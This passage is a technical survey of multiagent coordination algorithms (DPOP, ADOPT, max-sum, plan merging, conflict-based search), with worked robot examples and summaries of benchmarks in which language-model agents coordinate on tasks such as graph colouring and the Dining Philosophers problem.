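This procedure is a small case of DPOP, the Distributed Pseudotree Optimization Procedure. Petcu and Faltings's *A Scalable Method for Multiagent Constraint Optimization* presents DPOP, which is designed for any pattern of constraints. The agents arrange themselves in a tree in which any two agents that share a cost function lie on the same branch, one above the other. They then pass tables up from the leaves to the root, and choices back down. Building the tree takes about two messages for each pair of neighbours. After that, the number of messages grows in proportion to the size of the problem.

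The tables can become very large, though. If robots 1 and 3 also met at the doors, agent 3's best reply would depend on both of the other agents, and its table would need four entries instead of two, one for each combination of their choices. In general, a table covers every outside choice that affects the agents below. The largest number of choices that any table has to cover is the induced width, which measures how interconnected the constraints are. With d options per agent and induced width w, the largest table has dʷ entries. The induced width is 1 for a tree and 2 for a ring of any size.

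Petcu and Faltings tested DPOP on scheduling meetings in simulated organisations, with eight possible time slots per meeting. Between the smallest test, with 30 agents, and the largest, with 200, the number of messages rose from 95 to 610, but the largest table grew from 512 entries to about 260,000. They think many of the largest tables stayed inside a single agent that had to fit several of its own meetings together. If so, these tables took up memory but were not sent over the network.

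The best-known algorithm with the opposite strengths is ADOPT (Modi, Shen and colleagues, 2005). It uses the same kind of tree, but the agents try out choices instead of tabulating every possibility. Each agent keeps a lower and an upper bound on the cost of each of its options and picks the option with the lowest lower bound. Agents send their choices down the tree and their cost bounds back up. The search ends when the two bounds on the best plan meet.

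If the three robots take turns, agent 1 starts with N, which has the lowest cost as far as it knows. Agent 2 calculates that N would cost at least 3 and S at least 2, and picks S. Agent 3 picks N and reports a cost of 0. Agent 2 now knows that its part costs exactly 2 and tells agent 1. Agent 1 can stop without trying S, because N costs exactly 2 and the detour alone would make S cost at least 2. If the detour had cost only 1, agent 1 would have had to try S as well, and the other two agents would have had to work out new replies.

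In a long chain, when an agent near the top changes its choice, the agents below may have to restart their search. To save memory, each agent keeps bounds only for the current choices of the agents above it, so it may have to recompute bounds it has discarded. In the worst case, n agents with d options each send on the order of dⁿ messages, or about a billion for ten agents with eight options each. If those ten agents formed a ring, DPOP would need tables of only 64 entries.

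ADOPT's agents act on whatever estimates they have instead of taking turns. This avoids idle time, but the survey by Fioretto and colleagues cites evidence that out-of-date information can increase message traffic and that some synchronisation can help.

Petcu and Faltings compared the two algorithms on small problems of pointing sensors at areas to be observed. DPOP used 18 to 30 messages, and four improved versions of ADOPT used between 82 and 1,898. These problems suited DPOP, since their induced width was 2 and the largest messages held 64 values. DPOP's tables would have been larger on problems with a higher induced width, and a count of messages leaves out their size.

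People arranging a meeting also choose between many small messages and a few large ones. They can propose one time after another until everyone accepts, or they can all send their full calendars at the start. Durfee notes that most people do something in between and offer several times in each message. Fioretto and colleagues recommend DPOP and its relatives when agents have plenty of memory and a few large messages travel faster than many small ones, or when the induced width is small. Otherwise they recommend search methods, including several newer ones that are faster than the original ADOPT.

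### Giving up the guarantee

When exact methods are impractical, the agents can settle for a good plan instead of the best one. In a simple form of local search, they tell each other their current choices, and in each neighbourhood only the agent that can reduce the total the most changes its choice. From N, N, N, the three robots reach the best plan in one move, when agent 2 moves to S and lowers the total by 4. From S, N, N, however, agent 3 moves to S and the search stops at S, N, S. No single agent can lower the total of 3 there, even though N, S, N has a total of 2. Another method, the Distributed Stochastic Algorithm (DSA), makes the agents' moves partly random so that they can leave plans like this one, but it can't guarantee a good result either.

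Max-sum also uses cost tables but limits their size. Each agent repeatedly sends each neighbour a table with one entry for each value of a single variable, however densely the constraints connect the variables. Each entry summarises the cost or gain of that value, according to the messages the sender has received from its other neighbours. On the three-robot chain, max-sum finds the same plan as DPOP. If the constraints form a loop, an agent's own information can come back to it as if it were new. The messages may then never settle, and if they do, the resulting plan is not guaranteed to be the best one.

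Farinelli, Rogers and colleagues (2008) applied the max-sum algorithm to small wireless sensors in *Decentralised Coordination of Low-Power Embedded Devices Using the Max-Sum Algorithm*. In tests on graph colouring, where each agent has to choose a different colour from its neighbours, max-sum found solutions closer to DPOP's than DSA's were. It also coped with lost messages, and its total message size grew slowly with the number of agents, while DPOP's grew exponentially. An agent with many neighbours still has a lot to compute, because it may have to consider every combination of their choices.

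The table below gives the worst cases for n agents with d options each, where w is the induced width, k the largest number of neighbours any agent has, and r the number of rounds. The entries are growth rates, not exact counts.

| | ADOPT | DPOP | Max-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | dⁿ | n | r × n × k |
| Largest message | n | dʷ | d |
| Memory per agent | n + k × d | dʷ | dᵏ |
| Finds the best plan | Always | Always | Guaranteed only without loops |

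### Language models as the planners

All these algorithms need someone to write the costs down as numbers. Language-model agents can work from looser descriptions. To test whether they can also reconcile their plans, Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, gave groups of 16 agents three such problems, including graph colouring. Each agent exchanged messages only with its neighbours, for a fixed number of rounds. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Some groups received only the task, and others also received part or all of a standard algorithm as a description or as pseudocode.

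When there were enough colours for every agent to always find a free one, ordinary code running the algorithm solved every case, but the Gemini teams made errors. On a logarithmic error scale where 0 is perfect, they averaged 1.99 without guidance, 0.34 with pseudocode for the algorithm's helper functions and 0.76 with pseudocode for the whole algorithm.

More guidance sometimes made results worse. When agents had to pair up with neighbours, the full pseudocode raised the error from 1.03 to 2.61. Partial pseudocode did worse than no guidance in several of the Gemini results, although Rachmut and colleagues say it consistently beats no guidance. The harder versions of the problems call for a search through all the agents' options, and guidance based on that search gave mixed results. Even the code version of the search could not finish in the allotted rounds, and some Gemini teams did better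 than it.

These are weak models by current standards, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about newer ones. Still, it makes sense to run a known algorithm as code wherever the costs are available as numbers. Rachmut and colleagues describe hybrid designs in which language models translate people's requirements into cost tables and the algorithm makes the decisions.

Agents did better on a simpler problem in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models* (2025). GPT-4.1 agents on a grid divided up a set of destinations without a central planner, and the last agent arrived in close to the time achieved by an optimal solver. The paper attributes much of this result to structured prompts that spelled out the relevant quantities.

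### When one agent should collect everything

Alternatively, the agents can send all their cost tables to one agent, which solves the whole problem and sends back the choices. For the three robots, this takes four messages, no more than DPOP. Agents 1 and 3 each send agent 2 their detour costs, and agent 2 works out the best plan and tells each of them what to do.

Collecting all the constraints in one agent has a large advantage when most agents share constraints with one another. Suppose ten agents have eight options each, and every pair shares a cost table of 64 entries. The collecting agent already has the nine tables that involve it, so the others have to send it only the remaining 36, which contain 2,304 numbers. DPOP would send the same number of messages, nine up and nine down, but its largest table would have 8⁹ entries, or about 134 million. ADOPT's tables would be small, but it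 might need an enormous number of messages. The collecting agent may still have to consider up to about a billion combinations, but it can do so without sending any messages.

Collecting the whole problem in one place loses its advantage when a hundred agents form a chain. DPOP needs 198 messages with at most two numbers each, and every agent does a tiny calculation. Collecting would save no messages and would put all the computing on one machine. If agents could talk only to their neighbours, they would also have to relay one another's tables along the chain. Collecting is therefore more efficient when the constraints are tangled, the agents are well connected to the collector, and the whole problem is small enough for one machine to solve before the facts change. It also requires agents that are willing to reveal their costs.

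A compromise is to centralise only the parts of the problem where agents conflict. In OptAPO, an algorithm that Fioretto and colleagues describe, an agent that finds a conflict can act as mediator for its neighbours and solve their shared problem centrally. If solutions to overlapping problems still conflict, the mediators take in more agents. Fioretto and colleagues recommend OptAPO over other low-memory exact methods where this much sharing is acceptable, although mediators may duplicate one another's work. Later researchers corrected a timing flaw in the original version that could make it miss the best solution.

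Szekely, Neches and colleagues (2005), in *Plan Execution and Coordination*, proposed something similar for teams whose schedules break down, because they judged that fully distributed constraint solving required too much communication. The agents most affected form a group and elect a leader, which collects their tasks and options and looks for a new schedule that leaves everyone else's unchanged. If the leader finds none, more agents join the group. Leaders of different groups negotiate only when a merged group would be too large to solve centrally. They had not yet demonstrated this design, and it relied on tasks lasting minutes, so that a leader could spend tens of seconds finding a solution.

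The limit on what one agent can solve is lower when that agent is a language model. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents running on GPT-OSS-120B planned routes for robots that could collide. Three agents, each responsible for some of the robots, found collision-free plans in every run, and their plans were better than those of a single agent controlling all the robots. On a larger task, a team of six searched about twice as fast as the single agent in the median case. Giving one agent all the information would have saved messages, but that agent would have had to solve a harder problem in a single request.

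## Merging plans that were made separately

In plan merging, each agent first plans its own work as if it were alone, and the agents then look for places where their plans interfere. It is the simplest form of what Durfee calls distributed planning for distributed plans. No agent needs to hold the whole joint plan, because most steps in one agent's plan do not affect the others and can stay private.

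### Finding the unsafe situations

Durfee describes a merging method adapted from Georgeff's 1983 method. It assumes that each agent has a correct plan for itself, with the steps in a fixed order. Besides preconditions and effects, each action has "during" conditions, which are changes that last only while the action is under way. For example, a door must be free before a robot passes through it, is occupied during the passage, and is free again afterwards.

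One agent can collect the plans and merge them, or the agents can exchange them and share the work. The method has six steps:

1. Compare each action in one plan with each action in the other. If the conditions of the two actions never contradict each other, the actions are independent and can overlap.
2. If two actions cannot overlap, check whether one can follow the other. They are orderable if at least one order works, and they conflict if neither does.
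3. Drop every action that is independent of all the other agents' actions.
4. Mark the unsafe situations among the remaining actions. It is unsafe to start two actions together if they cannot overlap, and unsafe to start one before the other if only the opposite order works.
5. Spread the marking backwards to situations that lead unavoidably to an unsafe one.
6. Insert waits and signals that keep the agents out of all the marked situations.

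Suppose robots R1 and R2 each approach the shared door, pass through it and deliver their goods. Of the nine pairs of actions to compare, eight are independent, because approaching and delivering change only the robot's own position and load. The ninth pair is the two passages through the door. Neither robot can enter the doorway while the other is in it, but either can enter once the other is through. The passages are therefore orderable, and the method drops the other four actions.

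If each action were instantaneous, the six actions could occur in 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 orders that keep each robot's own steps in sequence. Dropping the independent actions leaves two orders, R1 first or R2 first. But the robots clash when they are in the doorway at the same time, and a list of instantaneous actions cannot show that overlap. Treating the start and end of each action as separate events gives twelve events and 924 possible orders, 400 of which put both robots in the doorway together. Keeping only the passages through the doorway leaves four events and six orders, of which four contain an overlap and two are safe. If each robot's plan had ten actions and only one involved the door, dropping the independent actions would reduce 184,756 orders of whole actions to two. The reduction is smaller when more of the actions depend on one another.

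The fifth step changes nothing here, because when both robots are at the door, either can safely go next. It matters when a situation is harmless in itself but has no way out. Suppose a narrow passage has two stretches, X and Y, each with room for one robot. R1 enters from one end and needs X and then Y, while R2 enters from the other end and needs Y and then X. If R1 is in X and R2 is in Y, they have not collided, but neither can move forward.

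Once both robots have finished a step, the agents can choose who moves next, so the situation is unsafe only if every next move is unsafe. This is true when R1 is in X and R2 is in Y, so the method marks that situation as unsafe. While both robots are still moving, nobody controls which will finish first, so the situation is unsafe if either order of finishing is unsafe. The method therefore also marks the situation where R1 is entering X while R2 is entering Y. The second robot then has to wait outside the passage until the first has left it, instead of waiting where the two would meet.

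### The merged plans

When R1 goes first, the merged plans follow the same four-minute schedule as before, but the signal and the wait are now part of the robots' own plans.

| Minute | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approach the door | Approach the door |
| 2 | Pass the door, then signal "clear" to R2 | Wait for "clear" from R1 |
| 3 | Deliver | Pass the door |
| 4 | Finished | Deliver |

If R1 sent the signal after delivering, the plans would still be safe, but R2 would wait an extra minute. If R1 sent it before passing through the doorway, R2 might enter at the same time.

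A badly placed wait can stop both robots permanently. Suppose each robot merges the plans for itself and adds a wait to its own plan so that the other can go first. Each then waits for a signal that the other will send only after passing through the doorway, so neither signal is ever sent. This is a deadlock, a loop in which every agent waits for another. R2 could also cause a deadlock by waiting in the doorway instead of in front of it, because R1 could not pass and so would never send its signal.

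Agents can find the first kind of deadlock before any of them moves. They draw an arrow from each step to the steps that must follow it, including one from each signal to the wait it ends. If the arrows form a loop, the plans will deadlock. In the faulty plans, the arrows run from R1's wait to its passage and its signal, then to R2's wait, passage and signal, and back to R1's wait. Both robots can prevent this by following the same rule, such as letting the lower-numbered robot go first.

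Fixing the order in advance also rules out a safe joint plan. If R1 takes eleven minutes to reach the door instead of one, R2 has to wait and the job lasts 14 minutes. If R2 could go first, it would finish after 3 minutes and R1 after 13. The program described in Stuart's *An Implementation of a Multi-Agent Plan Synchronizer* (1985) produces synchronised plans that allow every safe order of execution. At the door, a third program could allow either order by handing out a permit. Each robot would request, receive and return the permit, so the two passages would take six messages instead of the one needed with a fixed order.

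### When waiting is not enough

Waits and signals cannot resolve a conflict that occurs whichever action goes first. If R1 and R2 both plan to take the only trolley and keep it, the first to take it leaves the other without one, so one of them has to find a different plan.

*Distributed Graphplan* (Iwen and Mali, 2002) describes a merging program that can replace actions as well as reorder them. Two agents work on different parts of a goal using Graphplan, a planner that finds plans with as few time steps as possible. The program pads the shorter plan with empty steps, combines the plans step by step and runs the result forward to check it. If two actions clash, the program searches backwards from the goal for a substitute. To limit the search, it considers only actions that the agents had already found possible at that step. If this fails, it tries a plan one step longer.

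Iwen and Mali also looked for ways to avoid the repair. If the task is to turn two stacks of two blocks upside down, each agent can take one stack and their plans won't interfere. If a block from one stack starts on top of the other, a single planner can move it back and then divide the task. On blocks and delivery problems, the version that did this automatically was orders of magnitude faster than a single Graphplan planner. The agents also need enough equipment, because two delivery agents with only one truck still have to settle who uses it, even if their packages are unrelated.

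The agents can also keep their options open until they compare plans. In a method by Ephrati and Rosenschein that Durfee describes, each agent starts with a large set of plans that would reach its goal. In each round, every agent proposes a change it could make to the world with one action. The agents estimate how much work each resulting situation would leave for everyone, and adopt the best. They repeat this until no agent wants a further change. Each agent's plan becomes definite over these rounds, so a robot that can manage without the trolley may discover that it should. This method requires more planning at the start and a message from each agent in every round.

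### Signals and clock times

In the merged plans, R2 starts when it receives a signal from R1, but the robots could instead agree on a time. Suppose R2 is already waiting at the door, and R1 needs one to three minutes to reach the door and one minute to pass through, so it clears the door between minute 2 and minute 4. With an agreed time, R2 always enters at minute 4. With a signal that takes half a minute to arrive, R2 enters between minute 2.5 and minute 4.5. If signals take longer than two minutes, R2 always enters later than it would at the agreed time.

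The two methods also fail in different ways. A timetable assumes that the agents know the longest time each step can take and that their clocks agree. If R1 takes four minutes to reach the door, both robots enter the doorway at minute 4. If the clocks can differ by half a minute, the timetable needs a half-minute gap. A signal needs neither assumption, but the sender and the channel must both be working at the right moment. If the signal is lost, R2 waits instead of colliding, and it will wait forever unless it has a time limit. If the task has deadlines, the agents need to reason about clock times with either method.

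Some plans cannot follow a fixed timetable. Suppose the door locks itself one minute after R1 has cleared it. If R1 clears it at minute 2, R2 has to enter by minute 3. If R1 clears it at minute 4, R2 cannot enter before then. No single starting time works in both cases, but R2 can get through in either if R1 signals quickly that the door is clear. Stedl and Williams, in a paper for the *Workshop on Multiagent Planning and Scheduling* (Clement, 2005), use two standard terms for this difference. A plan is strongly controllable if some fixed timetable works however long the uncertain steps take. It is dynamically controllable if the agents can always succeed by choosing their starting times as they go, based on what has already happened.

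Stedl and Williams combine the two. They divide the team into groups whose members need close coordination, and assume that agents can talk freely within a group but perhaps not outside it. Their algorithm gives each group a window of time that is safe whatever happens in the other groups, so the groups don't need to message each other. Within a group, the agents adjust their timing as they work. One version of the algorithm keeps the groups as flexible as possible but can miss a workable timetable, while the other gives up some flexibility to make the windows fit.

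### Coordinating at different levels of detail

Agents can sometimes rule out conflicts without comparing their plans action by action. Two robots that work in different buildings, for example, only need to exchange addresses. Corkill used this idea in a distributed version of NOAH, a planner by Sacerdoti that starts with a rough plan and refines it in stages. In Durfee's description of Corkill's version, a planner with two goals gives a copy of the rough plan to a second agent. Each agent refines one goal and keeps only a rough model of the other's plan. As they add detail, the agents tell each other what they expect to change in the world.

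Durfee's example is a well-known puzzle with three blocks. Block C sits on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Agent 1 takes the goal "A on B" and agent 2 takes "B on C". Agent 2 learns that agent 1 is going to cover B, without knowing how. It needs B uncovered so that it can lift it, so it asks agent 1 to wait before that step. Agent 2 also has to wait, because agent 1 must take C off A before B goes on top of C. The resulting plans are:

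- **Agent 1:** put C on the table, signal agent 2, wait for agent 2's signal, put A on B.
- **Agent 2:** wait for agent 1's signal, put B on C, signal agent 1.

Each agent waits for the other, but at different points, so the waits do not form a loop. If agent 1 waited before moving C instead of after, both would wait forever.

In *Coordination as distributed search in a hierarchical behavior space*, Durfee and Montgomery (1991) let agents choose the level of detail at which they coordinate. The agents begin by exchanging their most abstract plans and setting aside any that cannot clash with another. If some are left, they either resolve the conflict at that level or go down a level and exchange more detailed descriptions of only those plans. To resolve a conflict, they rank themselves. The first agent sends out its plan, and the others change theirs to fit. The second agent then does the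 same for those below it, and so on. Before an agent confirms a change, it checks that its new plan still fits those of all the higher-ranked agents. The procedure is certain to end if there are finitely many levels and the agents cannot keep returning to earlier plans. The first agent never has to change its plan, so the ranking determines who has to adjust.

Resolving a conflict at an abstract level takes less searching and fewer messages, but it may restrict the agents more than necessary. Clement, Durfee and Barrett (2007), in *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination*, measured this trade-off in a factory example with a production manager, a facilities manager and an inventory manager. Each abstract plan carries a summary of the conditions that its detailed steps might need or change, and the coordinator uses these summaries to test combinations of plans. If the plans are compatible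 however the agents carry them out, the coordinator has a solution. If the plans cannot work together however they are carried out, it discards the combination. Otherwise it adds an ordering constraint, rules out one of the alternatives within a plan, or expands a plan into its parts and tests again.

At the top level, the coordinator took 1.9 seconds to compute a joint plan lasting 210 units of time. The three managers' plans last 90, 90 and 30 units alone, so this solution runs them one after another. At an intermediate level, the coordinator took 69 seconds and cut the joint plan to 180 units. With full detail, it took 667 seconds and reached 170. The best level therefore depends on how long a unit lasts. The table below adds the computing time to the duration of the plan, assuming that work starts only when the coordinator has finished.

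| Length of one unit | Top level | Intermediate level | Full detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 212 s | 249 s | 837 s |
| 10 seconds | 2,102 s | 1,869 s | 2,367 s |
| 5 minutes | 63,002 s | 54,069 s | 51,667 s |

The intermediate level is best when a unit lasts between about 2 seconds and 1 minute. These limits depend on computing times from Clement and colleagues' implementation on a single problem, and a faster computer would lower both. Going from the intermediate level to full detail took nearly nine times as much extra computing as going from the top level to the intermediate one, but saved a third as much time.

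### One door each, or an agreement at every crossing

The two delivery robots can settle their conflict at the most abstract level by keeping to separate doors, or they can negotiate each crossing. Suppose each robot makes 100 trips with one crossing per trip, and a trip takes 3 minutes through the near door or 5 minutes through the far door. If R1 always uses the near door and R2 the far door, R1 needs 300 minutes and R2 needs 500, and two messages at the start are enough. If they negotiate every crossing, each trip takes two messages. Suppose the exchange delays both robots by half a minute, and on 20 of the trips they arrive together and R2 waits another minute.

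| Arrangement | Messages | R1 | R2 | Total robot time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One door each | 2 | 300 min | 500 min | 800 min |
| Negotiation, half a minute per trip | 200 | 350 min | 370 min | 720 min |
| Negotiation, one minute per trip | 200 | 400 min | 420 min | 820 min |

Negotiation takes less total robot time than the fixed arrangement as long as each exchange takes less than 54 seconds. The limit for completing the last delivery sooner is higher, at 1 minute 48 seconds, because the fixed arrangement puts the whole detour on R2. If the robots could exchange messages while moving, negotiation would add almost no time apart from the occasional wait.

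A timetable could be better than either. If every trip took exactly three minutes, including one minute in the doorway, R2 could start a minute after R1 and the two would never meet. They would need two messages in all, and the total would be 601 minutes. However, small variations in trip length would add up and eventually bring the robots to the door together.

The rule of one door each is an example of what Shoham and other researchers call a social law, a ban on certain actions in certain circumstances, such as entering a junction at a red light. Durfee explains that designers can derive such laws by working backwards from the states they want to avoid to the combinations of actions that lead there, and forbidding enough actions to make those combinations impossible. This resembles the backward marking in plan merging, but designers do it once, before any agent has a plan. It is hard to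 avoid banning too much. For example, a law that kept both robots away from the doors would prevent collisions, but it would also stop the robots from making deliveries.

### Rules and negotiation among language-model agents

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) compares rules with negotiation in teams of language-model agents. It uses the Dining Philosophers, a classic problem in concurrent programming. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both forks beside it to eat. At each step, an agent can take the left or right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. If all five take their left forks at once, every fork is in use and nobody can eat.

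When agents acted simultaneously and without messages, the share of runs that deadlocked ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, across five models from 2025. Agents that chose their moves at random deadlocked in 13% of runs. Five copies of one model with the same instructions tend to make the same move, which makes deadlock likely in this task. When the agents took turns, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and the random agents never deadlocked. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of these runs, mostly because its agents waited too often and ran out of time, which the benchmark also counts as deadlock.

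Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several changes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the fixed rule, even-numbered agents were to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left.

| Change | Runs that deadlocked | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.146 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% | 0.557 |
| Fixed rule on which fork to take first | 0% | 0.733 |

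One round of messages hardly helped, probably because agents that read the same announcements can all change their minds in the same way. Three rounds took four to five times as many calls to the model, and even then the agents did what they had announced only 76% of the time. The rule about the order of taking forks gave more meals than three rounds of messages and took only one extra paragraph in the instructions. Unlike the door rule, it does not make anyone travel further.

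Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. This conclusion is too strong, because they tested the message rounds and the fork rule on only one model, with 20 to 30 runs each, and GPT-5.2 deadlocked far less often than Gemini under identical conditions. Still, the experiment shows that a weak model can avoid deadlock entirely if its instructions contain a suitable rule.

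Avoiding deadlock does not guarantee that any work gets done. Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 55% of the simultaneous runs, more than twice as often as GPT-5.2, but both teams ate about 0.45 meals per step. In a follow-up, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), a team of five Mistral-Small 24B agents earned an average reward of 0.827 without eating any meals, because the reward included a bonus for avoiding deadlock whether or not anyone ate. Training Qwen3-14B on this reward did not help. With five agents, the trained model ate fewer meals than the original (0.008 per step against 0.020) and deadlocked more often, although this was a single training run and both versions ate very little.

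## How dependence between agents drives the cost of planning

Even if every agent can see everything and communicate instantly and without limit, planning can still take too much computation, because it requires searching through combinations of the agents' actions. The size of that search depends mostly on how much the agents affect one another.

A robot on a grid can move in one of four directions or wait, so it has five choices at each step. Ten robots together have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, joint moves per step, and twenty have about 95 trillion. If the robots could not affect one another, ten separate planners would consider only 50 choices per step in total.

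Multi-agent path finding means getting a team of robots to their destinations without collisions, usually with the lowest total travel time. A planner can treat the team as one robot and search through the team's possible arrangements. One robot on an eight-by-eight grid can be in 64 places, but ten robots can be arranged in about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ ways. Sharon, Stern and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding*, timed this approach on such a grid with A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising positions first. The average time on the problems it solved rose from 8 milliseconds for three robots to 37 seconds for six. With seven robots, it solved fewer than 80% of the problems within five minutes.

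### When the pieces are independent

The Tower of Hanoi is the opposite extreme. Sixteen agents can finish a 64-step plan in the time it takes to solve three four-step pieces. The work can be divided this way because a planner can first solve the puzzle for the largest disk alone and then add the smaller disks one by one. Each move in the rough plan sets the goal of a small, separate search at the next level.

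In general, suppose a plan has n steps, each piece has k steps, and solving a piece takes time f(k). There are then (n − 1)/(k − 1) pieces, arranged in logₖ n levels. A single agent solves the pieces one after another, so its time grows in proportion to n. With enough agents, all the pieces on a level can be solved at the same time, so the total time is f(k) × logₖ n. The time f(k) may be exponential in k, but k stays the same as the puzzle grows.

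Knoblock showed in *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* that this kind of division can reduce an exponential search to a linear one for a single planner. Montgomery and Durfee (1993) extended the result to many agents in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving* and confirmed the logarithmic time in simulation. The agents used more total computing time than a single agent that divided the puzzle the same way, because they also had to send messages and keep track of one another.

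Most of these agents are idle much of the time. In the 64-step example, sixteen agents use 21 of their 48 available units of time, or 44%. For a plan of 4,096 steps, 1,024 agents would be busy only 22% of the time. Four agents would take 6 units instead of 3 to solve the 64-step puzzle, but they would be busy 88% of the time. Montgomery and Durfee used the same calculation to explain why eight agents tracking a vehicle could work at most 3.75 times as fast as one. The agents had to combine their results level by level.

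Logarithmic time depends on seven assumptions. Durfee assumes that the pieces are independent and equal in size, that there are enough agents, and that the coordination cost is negligible. He also assumes that the number of levels grows with the problem, that the ratio between levels is the fixed number k, and that the combined solution is not much longer than the best one.

Many tasks have only a few natural levels, such as robots and teams, so the number of levels cannot grow with the length of the plan. Suppose there are two levels and three choices at each step. A 64-step plan then has pieces of eight steps, and even with enough agents, planning takes as long as checking 2 × 3⁸, or about 13,000, sequences. A 256-step plan has pieces of sixteen steps, and the number of sequences rises to about 86 million. With pieces of four steps and as many levels as necessary, the numbers would be 243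 and 324.

Montgomery and Durfee also tried dividing a task that was harder to split up. They grouped simulated delivery robots into four teams, each working in one quarter of the area, and had team leaders negotiate with one another. When every package stayed within its quarter, the teams finished sooner than robots that negotiated individually. When packages could go anywhere, the teams were slower unless there were enough robots to make individual negotiation very slow. This was because robots had to leave packages at the boundary, and the next team had to negotiate again before collecting them.

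### Private and public actions

Most tasks lie between these extremes. *From One to Many* (Brafman and Domshlak, 2008) gives a way to measure how close a task is to each of them. A statement about the world is private to an agent if no other agent's actions need it, make it true or make it false. An action is private if its preconditions and effects involve only such statements, and public otherwise.

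Suppose ten trucks pass a parcel along a line of regions, and neighbouring regions share a depot. Driving is private, but loading or unloading the parcel at a shared depot is public, because it changes what the neighbouring truck can do. Each truck in the middle of the line needs only two public actions, loading and unloading the parcel, even if it passes hundreds of junctions in between.

Two quantities determine how hard it is to coordinate the trucks:

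- **The number of commitments, c.** This is the number of public actions that the busiest agent has to take, in whichever plan keeps that number lowest. In the relay it is 2, however many trucks there are.
- **The tree-width, w.** Link two agents if an action of one can supply or destroy a precondition of the other, and also if both can do this to the same third agent. The tree-width is the smallest induced width that any arrangement of these agents can give. It is 2 for the relay, because each truck has links to its neighbours and to the trucks next to them. If all n agents are linked to one another, it is n − 1.

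Brafman and Domshlak write these quantities as δ and ω. Their algorithm searches for the public actions first and fills in the rest later:

1. Allow each agent at most c commitments, starting with c = 1.
2. For each agent, list every possible sequence of up to c public actions, and give each action a place in the team's overall order.
3. Remove the sequences that the agent cannot carry out. To check a sequence, plan for that agent alone and see whether its private actions can take it from each public action to the next.
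4. Choose one sequence for each agent so that they fit together. Some agent must supply everything that a public action needs from outside, and no agent may undo it before the action takes place.
5. If no choice works, increase c by one and start again.

In the relay, each truck has at most four public actions, since it can load or unload at either depot, and the overall order has 20 places. This gives up to 3,120 sequences per truck and about 10³⁵ combinations for ten trucks. But the fourth step is a constraint problem of the kind that DPOP solves with cost tables, so the planner has to compare only three trucks at a time, which takes about 300 billion checks. With twenty trucks, the number of checks rises roughly 130-fold to about 40 trillion, while the number of full combinations rises to about 10⁸².

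### Why the number of agents matters less

For n agents with at most a public actions each, the number of sequences per agent, D, is at most on the order of (nca)ᶜ⁺¹. The time to find a plan is then at most on the order of

n × T × D + n × Dʷ⁺¹

where T is the time it takes to check one sequence by planning for a single agent. The first term covers the private planning in step 3, and the second covers the fitting together in step 4.

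The number of agents, n, appears in this bound but never in an exponent. More agents mean more places in the overall order, and so more sequences for each agent, as well as more groups to compare. If c and w stay the same as the team grows, the numbers of sequences and groups grow only polynomially with n. If every agent is linked to every other, w + 1 equals n, the second term becomes n × Dⁿ, and the planner again has to search through the whole team's combinations.

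A polynomial bound can still be large. Moving one parcel should not take 300 billion checks, and Brafman and Domshlak themselves called for more practical algorithms. T can also be exponential in the size of one agent's private problem, so the result is most useful for large teams whose members each have a fairly simple job. If one agent's private problem is nearly as large as the whole task, dividing the task saves little computation.

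The bound also depends on how many commitments the busiest agent needs. Two delivery robots that share a door have the lowest possible tree-width for agents that interact, but if each makes 100 trips, each needs at least 100 commitments. Giving each robot its own door makes every passage private, so the planner no longer has to coordinate them, but the second robot has to take detours.

Tree-width also depends on what agents' commitments specify. Suppose an assembly robot needs a part that any of 50 trucks could bring. All the trucks affect the same robot, so they are all linked to one another and the tree-width is 50. In Brafman and Domshlak's improved version, each commitment specifies which agent will supply each condition and when. The trucks then don't need to be checked against one another, and the tree-width falls to 1. Each agent has more possible sequences, but the increase is modest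 if each public action needs only a few conditions from other agents.

### Planning alone and repairing collisions

The bound is little help in path finding. Any robot might use almost any cell, so nearly every move is public and the number of commitments can be as large as the number of steps in a path. In a given problem, however, most of the possible collisions never happen. Conflict-based search, the algorithm that Sharon and colleagues introduced, does extra work only for collisions that turn up:

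1. Find the shortest path for each robot as if the others did not exist.
2. Check the paths against each other. If there are no collisions, stop.
3. If two robots would be in the same cell at the same time, make two copies of the plan. In one copy, ban the first robot from that cell at that time, and in the other, ban the second robot. In each copy, find a new path for the banned robot only.
4. Take the copy with the lowest total travel time, among all those made so far, and return to step 2.

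The algorithm does the same when two robots try to swap places. In any safe plan, at least one of the two robots is somewhere else at the time of the collision, so every safe plan remains possible in at least one of the two copies. Because the algorithm always continues with the copy that has the best plan, the first safe plan it finds is also the best one.

The two delivery robots' paths take three steps each, for a total of 6. Both robots reach the door at the second step, so conflict-based search makes two copies of the plan, with a different robot waiting in each. Both copies are solutions with a total of 7. If each robot had 100 equally short ways to approach the door, the joint search would expand 10,003 pairs of positions, while conflict-based search would expand 214 single positions. On the eight-by-eight grid with six robots, conflict-based search took an average of 20 milliseconds,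 compared with 37 seconds for the joint search.

On a sparse map, where few paths meet, planning takes little more computation than one short search per robot. A narrow corridor can require much more. If two robots meet head-on in a corridor with room for one, making one of them wait one step only moves the collision to another cell. An algorithm that resolves collisions one at a time tries one small delay after another, and every collision doubles the possibilities. Li, Harabor and colleagues (2021) report in *Pairwise Symmetry Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding Search* that the algorithm examines on the order of 2ᵏ⁺¹ plans for a corridor of length k. With only two robots, that is 16 plans for a corridor of length 3 and about two million for a corridor of length 20.

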